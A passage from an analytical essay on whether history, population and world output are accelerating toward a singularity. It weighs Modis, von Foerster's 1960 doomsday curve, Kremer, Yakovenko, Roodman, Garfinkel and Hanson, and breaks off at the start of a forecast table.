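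Kurzweil's reply also doesn't address Schmidhuber's suggestion about memory. A line that would have pointed at the present in any century would also result from uneven memory of the past, so it is weak evidence even for the modest claim that events have sped up.

### Modis expects a slowdown

Modis accepts the milestones but rejects the idea of an explosion. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He also assumes that all his milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. By this measure, the cluster of events around 1950, which includes the transistor and nuclear energy, added about 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance.

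He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these jumps in complexity, using the milestone's number instead of its date as the horizontal axis. On the exponential curve, the next gaps between milestones last 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, each a little under half the one before. Even an infinite series of gaps shrinking this way adds up to only about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would have followed the last one, in 1995, by about 2020. This means that a curve that is exponential by milestone number is hyperbolic by calendar date. On the logistic curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990, and the next gaps lengthen to 38, 45, 69 and 124 years.

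Modis gives the logistic fit a confidence level of 70% and the exponential fit 30%, and warns that these figures leave out some sources of error. The case for a slowdown depends heavily on the most recent events in the list, where the gaps are 314, 125, 50 and then 45 years. Of the outside sources, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, so Modis supplied recent events himself. Where a cluster held a single entry, he assigned its uncertainty arbitrarily.

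About twenty years later, Modis checked the forecasts in an update. The exponential curve had placed milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve placed the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. His finding that the exponential forecast failed depends on his own judgment of what qualifies as a milestone.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) treats AI as a milestone comparable with the internet that has already arrived, sooner than his earlier logistic curve predicted. He still finds complexity near its maximum, both there and in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026).

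Korotayev also expects a slowdown, even though his formula goes to infinity. He reads the date when it does so as a sign that the pace of change is turning downward, partly because world population stopped following a similar curve in the early 1970s. We cannot tell from the milestones whether he or Kurzweil is right about what comes next.

### From continuous time to steps

Bellina and colleagues look for a process that could produce such a curve, and propose that new things arise when people or nature combine existing ones. Let M be the number of milestones so far, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, set how often combinations succeed, with larger combinations succeeding less often. Adding up all the possible combinations gives

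dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M,

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by 1 + α. If ρ is that rate and β = ln(1 + α), then

dρ/dt = βρ², with the solution ρ = 1/(β(t* − t)),

where t* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. This has the same form as the two fits, with 1/β in the place of 2.054 or 1.886.

The infinity arises because, in continuous time, every increase in the rate immediately feeds the next increase. In a model with fixed steps, the rate stays constant until each step ends. With β = 1, a starting rate of 1 and steps of one year, the continuous formula reaches infinity after one year. The stepwise rate is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, so it grows very fast but remains finite at every date.

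With a stepwise version of their model, Bellina and colleagues forecast the next milestones for 2045 and, much more speculatively, 2065. The second date falls after the end date of their continuous model, and they conclude that the idea of a singularity does not apply to the stepwise one. But each step here lasts exactly as long as the gap between two milestones, so the steps shrink as events speed up. The gaps run 45 years, 30, 20, 13 and so on, each about 66% as long as the one before. If the series continues forever, the gaps add up to about 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would arrive before about 2103.

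The steps need a minimum length to remove the infinity. In practice, this is a delay that does not shrink as everything else speeds up, such as the time people need to learn about an invention and build on it.

US patents are a useful comparison because the patent office recorded them at the time, so nobody had to choose them in hindsight. Their number has grown exponentially since about 1900, not hyperbolically. Bellina and colleagues explain this with the same kind of combination. Each patent combines technological codes, the categories the office uses to describe an invention, and the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes grew only linearly over time, at least until 1980, so the number of patents grew exponentially.

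In the milestone model, every new milestone becomes an ingredient for the next, but a new patent seldom adds an ingredient. By 2020, there were 160,586 patent codes, and it took about 821 patents to add one more. Whether combining ingredients leads to an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the results become new ingredients.

### Choosing the events independently

To test the pattern properly, researchers would need to fix a rule for choosing events before seeing the curve, and the rule would have to mean the same thing in every era. For instance, they might count every change that doubled the energy available per person or the number of people a given area could feed. Modis's method would not qualify, because it draws bins around the clusters. The rule would also have to specify where the list begins, since *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes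 cosmic development as slowing down for the first few billion years.

Old chronologies offer another test, because the people who compiled them didn't know what would come later. If the hyperbola ending in 2029 is real, milestones around 1800 were arriving about 110 years apart, and a list printed then should show gaps that stop shrinking at roughly that length. If the pattern arises because people remember recent events more readily, the same list should show gaps of a few decades or less just before publication, and later lists should omit most of those recent events. Adams is only one example, but he fits the second explanation better. In 1909 he expected two changes of phase within twelve years, while the hyperbola gives a gap of nearly 60 years for that date.

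## What became of the population curve due to reach infinity in 2026?

World population tests the idea of acceleration better than a list of great events does, because people can be counted. In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published the best-known test of this kind, *Doomsday*. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is about five weeks away. GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics*, a site that compiles population statistics, lists a population of 8.3 billion for January 2026, growing at 0.84% a year.

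### The forecast

The engineers started from the usual equation, dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is births minus deaths per person per year. Ecologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because animals compete for food, and this gives the logistic curve that fruit flies follow in a milk bottle. The engineers argued that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, and a population that cooperates closely enough resembles a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may play better, so they let a rise with N:

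a = a₀N^(1/k), with the solution N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, mostly from encyclopaedias, almanacs and statistical yearbooks, and left out those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. Since k is almost exactly 1, the curve is very nearly the simplest hyperbola, in which the growth rate is proportional to the population.

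The date had a margin of error of five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke. It matches the fitted decimal, but the physicist Yakovenko points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that it was also von Foerster's birthday. The engineers also playfully extended the curve backward. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is reasonable, but puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began.

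Their serious purpose was to argue for birth control. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold families to just above two children, perhaps through taxes. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* interprets von Foerster's paper as a prediction that the old pattern of growth was about to end. That interpretation is generous, because the paper concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and that people's descendants would be squeezed to death before they starved.

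### More people, more ideas

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a mechanism by which extra people make everyone more productive. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and all of its members can use them.

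Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which growth stops. Let A be the level of technology, p the population, g the research productivity of one person, and 1 − α the share of output that goes to land. Income per person is then A × p^(α − 1), because more people on the same land each produce less. If income always returns to the same level, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With a land share of one-third, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. The growth rate of technology is gp, so the growth rate of population is

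gp/(1 − α).

This is proportional to the population itself, as in the 1960 formula.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods from a million years ago to 1990. The growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. Growth began accelerating well before modern industry. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600.

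The figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology and are very rough. More fundamentally, the regression can't show what caused the acceleration. If technology had sped up for some unrelated reason, population and its growth rate would still have risen together.

Kremer therefore looked for regions that had been cut off from one another. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been ahead when Columbus and later sailors restored contact. The last column of the table gives the density Kremer's model predicts when he sets its one free constant to match the Old World.

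| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculates that five regions would fall into the right order by chance once in 120 times.

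This is good evidence that size mattered, but weaker evidence that the number of inventors was the reason. A larger landmass also has more plants and animals worth domesticating, and more neighbours to trade with. The model also fits the data poorly. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and matching the Old World's density requires a feedback more than six times as strong as the one in Kremer's regression.

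Kremer's model makes predictions for the world as a whole, or for regions with no contact, but not for countries that can copy one another's inventions. This is his answer to the objection that China and India, with their huge populations, have not led the modern world in technology. He argues that Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, and that its own population has little to do with it. He also allows research productivity to depend on income, so a populous country could produce less research than a small, rich one.

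### Why the curve broke

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration would stop. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, so as technology improves faster, population has more trouble keeping up and income per person starts to rise. In poor societies, higher income makes population grow faster. Above some level of income, population growth slows because parents' time becomes more valuable, women's wages rise, and children need more education, even though there is more food than ever.

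Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, which makes the population surge, and birth rates fall later. Worldwide, women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. In more than half of all countries, the average is now below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population constant in the long run.

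The forecast nevertheless looked accurate for a long time. The table compares the 1960 formula with Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and with the World Bank figure for 2023 that Yakovenko uses.

| Year | Formula, billions | Count, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2023 | about 50 | 8.06 |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1990 the formula was only 6% too low, slightly better than in 1960. It predicted growth of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s, but the population actually grew by 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. The acceleration had ended about twenty years before 1990, when the forecast still looked good to anyone who checked only the number of people. The formula overtook the real population during the 1990s. For 1998 it gives 6.4 billion,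 while DeLong (1998) put the population at 6 billion.

### The same curve upside down

Yakovenko returned to the forecast with better data, from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plots 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. If N = C/(t_s − t), then

1/N = (t_s − t)/C,

so a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the end date t_s. An advantage of this plot is that nobody has to choose the end date before drawing it.

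He models the growth rate before 1700 as 1/T + N/C. When the population is small, the constant 1/T dominates and growth is almost exponential. He finds this pattern from 10,000 to 3000 BC, with T = 2,800 years, or growth of about 0.036% a year. (His abstract gives T as 2,080 years, apparently a slip, since the text uses 2,800 throughout and only that value agrees with the other constants of the fit.) As the population grew, N/C became the larger term and growth sped up slowly. On this course the population would have reached infinity in 3130.

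Around 1693 the line becomes about four times as steep and heads for zero in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He supports this with a correlation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide, which rose by 17.7 parts per million for every additional billion people from 1700 to 2000. We would expect this correlation if fossil fuels allowed the population to grow, but also if more people simply burned more fuel, and he thinks both happened.

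The date of the change is less certain than it looks. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, used the same kind of plot with different population estimates and found no effect of the Industrial Revolution. He found interruptions between 500 BC and AD 500 and between 1200 and 1400, with hyperbolic growth before and after each. Kremer's tests show a break in 1800 if the data stop in 1960, but not if they continue to the present. All three agree that growth sped up over the long run, which is a safer conclusion than any one date for the change.

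After 2000, the points in Yakovenko's plot rise above the straight line. He bends the line so that it never touches zero:

N = C/√((t_s − t)² + τ²), with τ = 32 years.

Yakovenko's curve replaces the infinity in 2030 with a peak of 8.23 billion people. The world has probably passed that number already. The United Nations (2024) put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and GlobeChart puts it at 8.3 billion at the start of 2026. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower (8.062 billion in 2023), but at 0.84% growth a year even that count would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The excess is small, but the population is also growing about twice as fast as his curve predicts, which is about 0.4% a year by now.

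The forecasts differ far more after 2030. Yakovenko's curve falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, while *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) reports a UN projection of 10 billion for 2061. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw et al. (2026) get 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076 by fitting a logistic model only to the period in which growth has been slowing.

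Yakovenko's steep decline comes from the square in his formula, which makes the curve fall after 2030 exactly as it rose before. No data from after a peak exist to support that symmetry. He explains the timing by arguing that the time scale of growth can't become much shorter than a human life. The shortest time scale on his curve is 64 years, which corresponds to growth of about 1.6% a year. But the population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, which already exceeded this supposed limit. He allows that the peak could come a decade or two later, and the UN's forecast has moved closer to his. The UN has lowered its projection for 2100 by 700 million over ten years.

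### Could Charlemagne have predicted it?

Bellina and colleagues write that Charlemagne would have projected the singularity 300 years ahead, to about 1100, and Napoleon only 30 years ahead, to about 1830. This seems to contradict a popular version of this story, in which the trend was so regular that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with modern methods would have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century.

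The second claim rests on a misreading. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday "accurately within 300 years", Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These are margins of error around 2026. In the same passage, they put their own margin at about 10 years, when doomsday was 66 years away. Each margin is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time remaining. At that rate, an Egyptian making the prediction in 1000 BC might have been wrong by several centuries.

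The popular claim uses different data, the doubling times of world output, plotted on logarithmic axes against the number of years before 2020. This graph requires choosing 2020 as the end date before plotting the data. As with the lists of great events, the oldest points would fit an end date decades later about equally well.

We can try the experiment on population with Kremer's figures. For each observer in the table, we take two counts available to that observer, draw a straight line through the values of 1/N, and find the year when the line reaches zero.

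| Observer's date | Counts used | Predicted infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 2000 and 1000 BC | about AD 170 |
| AD 200 | AD 1 and 200 | about 1890 |
| AD 400 | 200 and 400 | never |
| 800 (Charlemagne) | 600 and 800 | about 2800 |
| 1600 (Elizabeth I) | 1400 and 1600 | about 1960 |
| 1800 (Napoleon) | 1600 and 1800 | about 2110 |

A forecast from two population counts is crude, and fitting more counts improves it. Nielsen's line for AD 500 to 1200 reaches zero in about 2013, and his line for 1400 to 1950 does so in about 2037. A medieval observer with modern population estimates could therefore have come surprisingly close to 2026. An ancient observer with such estimates would have been far off, because Nielsen's line for 10,000 to 500 BC reaches zero around 100 BC. Neither observer had these estimates, which historians put together much later.

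Bellina and colleagues are therefore right on the larger point that the predicted date depends heavily on where the data end. The popular claim holds reasonably well for about the last eight hundred years, but not for antiquity.

### What the failure is evidence of

No real population could reach infinity, so the failure alone is not evidence against the feedback that produced the curve. It is still evidence against relying on a good fit, because the curve matched two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7%, yet growth had stopped accelerating within a decade or so of its publication.

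In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, ideas increase food and income, and higher income leads to more people. The last step failed because richer parents chose to have fewer children, not because of hunger or a shortage of inventions. The 1960 paper had no variable for what parents want, so its equation could not predict this, although the paper's authors hoped that people would deliberately bring about something similar. The failure is therefore weak evidence about a loop in which something other than children supplies the extra researchers, as AI might.

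The modern slowdown may not have been the first. In Nielsen's reconstruction, population growth reached about 0.25% a year in 500 BC, on a curve that would have reached infinity within four centuries. By AD 500 growth had dropped to about 0.07% a year. It then began to accelerate again, but took about a thousand years to return to its earlier rate. The evidence is weak, since estimates for AD 1 differ from their average by up to 30%, and nobody has shown that the ancient slowdown had anything in common with the modern one. But if the ancient slowdown happened, the modern pause of sixty years is too short to show whether the long acceleration is over.

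## Does the record of world output point to a further acceleration?

World population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, kept growing quickly even as people had fewer children. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. He also thinks output is a better guide than population to how much a society can invent. Output may therefore still show the long acceleration that population no longer does.

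### How researchers estimate ancient output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. For early dates, the income estimate is mostly an assumption. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people each earning $400 a year, for a total output of $1.6 billion. These figures are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, and $400 is the income that the economic historian Angus Maddison considered bare subsistence.

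Maddison put average world income at $467 in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series drops from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

DeLong used a different method to extend the record back a million years. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. DeLong applied this relationship to Kremer's population figures to estimate income in earlier periods. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that the relationship comes from a time when people were escaping the Malthusian limit on income, and may not hold for periods when they were stuck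 at it. DeLong's method gives a rise in income per person from $404 to $494 during the first millennium, while Maddison estimates a slight fall.

In Roodman's series, almost all growth in output before 1500 comes from population growth. Population rose about 105-fold between 10,000 BC and 1500, from 4 million to roughly 420 million, while income per person rose only 1.4-fold. The early output figures are therefore nearly the population figures expressed in dollars, so a similar pattern in both is not independent evidence. Since 1500, population has grown roughly 18-fold and income per person roughly 17-fold, so the two have contributed about equally.

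Early growth is invisible on an ordinary chart. In DeLong's figures, the relatively fast growth of the early Iron Age added less than $10 billion to annual world output per century, while the modern economy added that much every three days, according to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012). Percentage growth rates are more informative. They range over five orders of magnitude in the same data, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports, so a constant growth rate clearly doesn't describe the whole record.

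The chart of doubling times against years before 2020 comes from the popular essay *1960* (2019). Its horizontal axis requires choosing an end date, but the essay notes that a similar pattern appears when doubling times are plotted against the size of the economy, which requires no end date.

### Roodman's model

Roodman starts from the formula

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is world output and s is a constant. B measures how strongly growth responds to size, like e in the general formula for hyperbolic growth, so growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. AI Impacts gets a similar result from DeLong's figures, equivalent to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

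Earlier researchers usually fitted a smooth curve and treated each departure from it as a separate error. But a plague leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, so its effects carry over into later centuries. Roodman's full equation includes this:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

Here Y is output, now subject to chance, and δ is a constant rate of growth or decay from other causes, which turns out to be a very slow decay. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a random change over an instant and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history was.

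The solution uses the variable X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. X follows a process that economists use to model interest rates, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. Known formulas give the probability that X reaches zero by any given date. With B = 1 and population in place of output, X is the 1/N that Yakovenko plotted.

Roodman simulated histories starting from the actual output of 10,000 BC. In one of the first twenty, the economy took off by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. The range is much narrower when the simulations start from the output of 2019. The median date at which output becomes infinite is then 2047, with a margin of error of 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That chance assumes the equation is right, so it mainly shows that the equation allows almost no other outcome.

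| Data used | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early output up to 2.7 times as high | 0.62 | 2043 |
| The same, with early output up to 63% lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, one figure per year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

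The date hardly changes when Roodman alters the ancient figures, because the time until output becomes infinite depends mostly on the recent size of the economy and on B. Errors in the old data therefore have little effect on the date, but the equation could still be wrong. When Roodman includes the estimates from before 10,000 BC and uses annual figures after 1950, the equation implies that an economy as small as that of a million years ago had a 98% chance of never taking off. Either humanity was very lucky or the equation leaves out something important, and Roodman says it surely does.

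### Where the model fails

If the model were right, actual output would fall above and below its predictions in no particular order. Roodman tested this by fitting the model only to the data before each date and then predicting the next figure. Output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in 95% of the simulations that started in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier surge. Since 1990 the figures have all been low relative to the predictions. Growth was much faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier record implied, and in recent decades it has been slower and steadier.

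The recent failure is more serious than the predicted date suggests. A curve with T years left before infinity grows at a rate of 1/(B × T), so in 2019, with 28 years left, world output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. It actually grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. By 2026 the curve requires about 9%, well above growth in any year since 1950. The paper reappeared as Roodman (2026), but its text is still dated June 2020 and its data still end in 2019.

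The median predicted date of infinite output has also moved later, from 2031 when Roodman stops the same series in 2000 to 2047 with data up to 2019. Nineteen more years of data therefore made the predicted date sixteen years later, even though the economy doubled in size. Steady exponential growth would have made it nineteen years later.

We can also restart the curve from the actual growth rate. If growth was 3.7% in 2019 and B is still 0.55, the curve reaches infinity around 2069. If growth had been 2.5%, it would do so around 2092. Both dates assume that the acceleration resumes immediately and at full strength, which has not happened in the past half century.

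### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman thinks the projection of infinite output in 2047 shows that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable. He does not expect output to become infinite.

A hypothetical economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If investment grows in proportion to output, the next generation adds 4 units to each input, taking them from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. The generation after that adds 36 units to each, and output reaches 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output therefore grows 4-fold in the first generation, 9-fold in the second and 49-fold in the third.

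The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow helped to create in the 1950s, avoids this by leaving technology and labour outside the loop. They grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain, and those rates limit how fast everything else can grow in the long run. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because it is built into them. Once output can affect every input, an economy almost never settles into steady positive growth, but either explodes or decays. In one pair of his simulations, a difference of 0.3% in the starting stocks determines whether the economy stays poor permanently or takes off around 1800.

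Roodman also added a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself but shrinks as the economy uses it. In this simulation, the economy took off about a thousand years earlier, then used up its resources and collapsed to almost nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people in the simulation do not change their behaviour as resources run out. But it shows that a model can produce accelerating growth without reaching infinity, so predictions of infinite output are not a good reason to reject all models of accelerating growth.

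Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, also see the infinity as a sign that the system's behavior will change. They date the infinity to 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output. They think the change has already begun, because population growth peaked around 1970.

Roodman is right that steady growth needs an explanation. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth there has fallen from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. This is some evidence against the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that population growth keeps economic growth steady, although a rising share of people working in research could have made up the difference. But an explosion also requires output to keep turning into more inputs, including people, and that link weakened when people began having fewer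 children as they grew richer. When Roodman's model is fitted to population alone, its median date for the explosion moves to 2175. His argument that growth is unstable applies to the present only if something else can make up for the slower population growth.

### Garfinkel's objection to the data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. Growth certainly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth rise over ten thousand years.

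His main complaint is that most of the early data are guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an atlas by McEvedy and Jones, published decades earlier. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman takes his early population figures from the same atlas.

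Whether growth sped up or slowed down after AD 1 can depend on a single population estimate. Kremer's figures put the population at 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies average growth of 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% between then and 1500. If the population in AD 1 were actually 255 million, one and a half times as many, the two rates would be 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth would have slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible, since the source that Roodman uses for the uncertainty in his data gives a margin of 75% either way for AD 1.

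Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data, including estimates of past populations based on radiocarbon dates. The best-supported datasets were at least weakly in tension with smooth acceleration, though he concluded that we know little about growth before modern times. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to early growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but argued that this mostly leaves us with what we would have believed without them. A model with two sudden jumps in growth has more adjustable parameters than one with a continuous rise, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Growth also rose gradually after 1500, where the data are better, and a few exponentials joined together fit that period badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting centuries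 need not look like two clean exponentials. Crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, may also have given population a one-time boost.

Christiano's argument from simplicity has some force, but it can't replace missing data. Other researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. In *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, Nielsen (2017) fits hyperbolas to Maddison's output figures and claims that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth, though most economic historians disagree. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) finds a break and dates it to about 1700, but only after assuming that history consists of six difficult steps.

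### Does B have to equal one?

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing the wrong value of B. If B = 1, as in Kremer's model, the growth rate is proportional to size, but growth accelerates with any B above zero. Evidence against B = 1 is therefore not evidence against acceleration, and Roodman's own estimate of B is only about 0.5.

He is right about the mathematics, but the early data do not clearly show that B is above zero either. When Garfinkel fitted the population figures up to 1700 and let B vary, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady exponential growth and an acceleration nearly as strong as Roodman's. The case for a positive B comes mainly from the contrast between the modern era and everything before it, which a single jump in the growth rate would also produce.

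Roodman also accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. Holden Karnofsky, who has used Roodman's projection to argue that this could be the most important century in history, considers this possibility in *A note on historical economic growth*. He thinks the data fit a continuous acceleration reasonably well but is far from confident. If the data turned out to show separate phases, he would need to replace Roodman's projection. His best guess is that the replacement would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, because the economist Robin Hanson gets a broadly similar result by extrapolating from past phases. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason for the phases to follow a regular pattern. He could also still rely on the economic models in which automating both research and production leads to explosive growth, though they would have less support from history.

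Karnofsky can also still answer the objection that explosive growth would break a long pattern of constant growth. On either account, fast growth has lasted only about two hundred years, after thousands of years of much slower growth. This is a good reply to anyone who treats growth of 2% or 3% a year as a law of nature, but it gives no reason to expect the next change in any particular century.

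### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson has the best-developed theory of separate phases. Hanson (2000) wanted to know whether a much longer record of growth could justify the high stock prices of the time, which investors were defending with about a century of data. He modelled world output as a sum of exponentials:

Y = a₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/D₃),

where t is time and each D is the doubling time of one growth mode. The mode with the shortest doubling time starts out far too small to notice, but eventually it overtakes the others and the whole economy grows at its rate.

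In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson gives doubling times of about 250,000 years for foraging, 1,000 years for farming and 15 years for industry. Farming was therefore 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry was about 67 times as fast as farming. If the next mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, its doubling time will be between

15 years / 250 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks, and

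15 years / 67 = 0.22 years, or just under three months.

Hanson's own figures imply somewhat faster growth. His 2000 paper gives a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less, and the later post gives a month or less. Since each past transition took less time than one doubling in the old mode, he expects that the next would take the economy from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month in about five years. The new mode might last only a year or so.

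This extrapolation rests on two ratios. Hanson adds two older growth modes, one for animal brains, which doubled in size about every 30 million years, and one for genomes, which doubled about every half billion years. Brains grew only 17 times as fast as genomes. If the next speed-up were that small, the economy would double about every eleven months. But the size of a genome or a brain may not measure the same kind of growth as world output.

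The answer also depends on which periods count as growth modes. World output grew from about $240 billion in 1500 to $741 billion in 1820, doubling about every 195 years. These centuries of ocean trade and new crops could reasonably count as a separate mode. The last two speed-ups would then be 5-fold and 13-fold, and the next doubling time would be between one and three years. That would still be a revolution, but the economy would take decades to grow as much as it would in a year or two of Hanson's next mode.

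The timing is even less certain. Hanson assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, and expects the next transition within roughly a century. Farming lasted for about ten doublings and foraging for perhaps eight to twelve. Output doubled 6.6 times between 1820 and 2019, so if industry lasts for a similar number, the transition would come between about 2040 and 2100. If we count from 1500 instead, output has already doubled more than eight times, and the transition could come at any time. But genomes and brains went through about 19 and 17 doublings, and if industry did the same, the transition would come between 2175 and 2205.

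The formula does not explain why a new mode begins, either. Taken literally, it implies that the industrial economy already existed in 10,000 BC and has doubled 800 times since, so it must have started at far less than a trillionth of a cent. Hanson suggests that a faster mode begins when something unblocks a powerful feedback loop. He warns that people can imagine many such loops, but history contains only about five jumps to a faster mode, so hardly any loop can be strong enough to cause one. He considers the intelligence explosion only one possibility among thousands.

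Hanson expects the next jump in growth to come from machines that can replace almost all workers. Factories can already double the stock of machinery in weeks or months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could make the workers too, the economy could grow as fast as the stock of machinery. Machines that replace workers would only need to be about as capable as people, so Hanson thinks this would happen before any intelligence explosion. His argument depends more on these facts about factories than on the ratios between past growth modes.

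### Forecasts for this century

The conventional forecast is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up with richer ones. At 2.5% a year, the world economy would be about seven times as large in 2100 as it was in 2019. Roodman's fitted curve reaches roughly that size in 2037.

| Account of history | Growth in 2028 | Output in 2050, if 2019 = 1 |
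|---|---|---|
| Steady growth at 2.5% a year | 2.5% | 2.1 |
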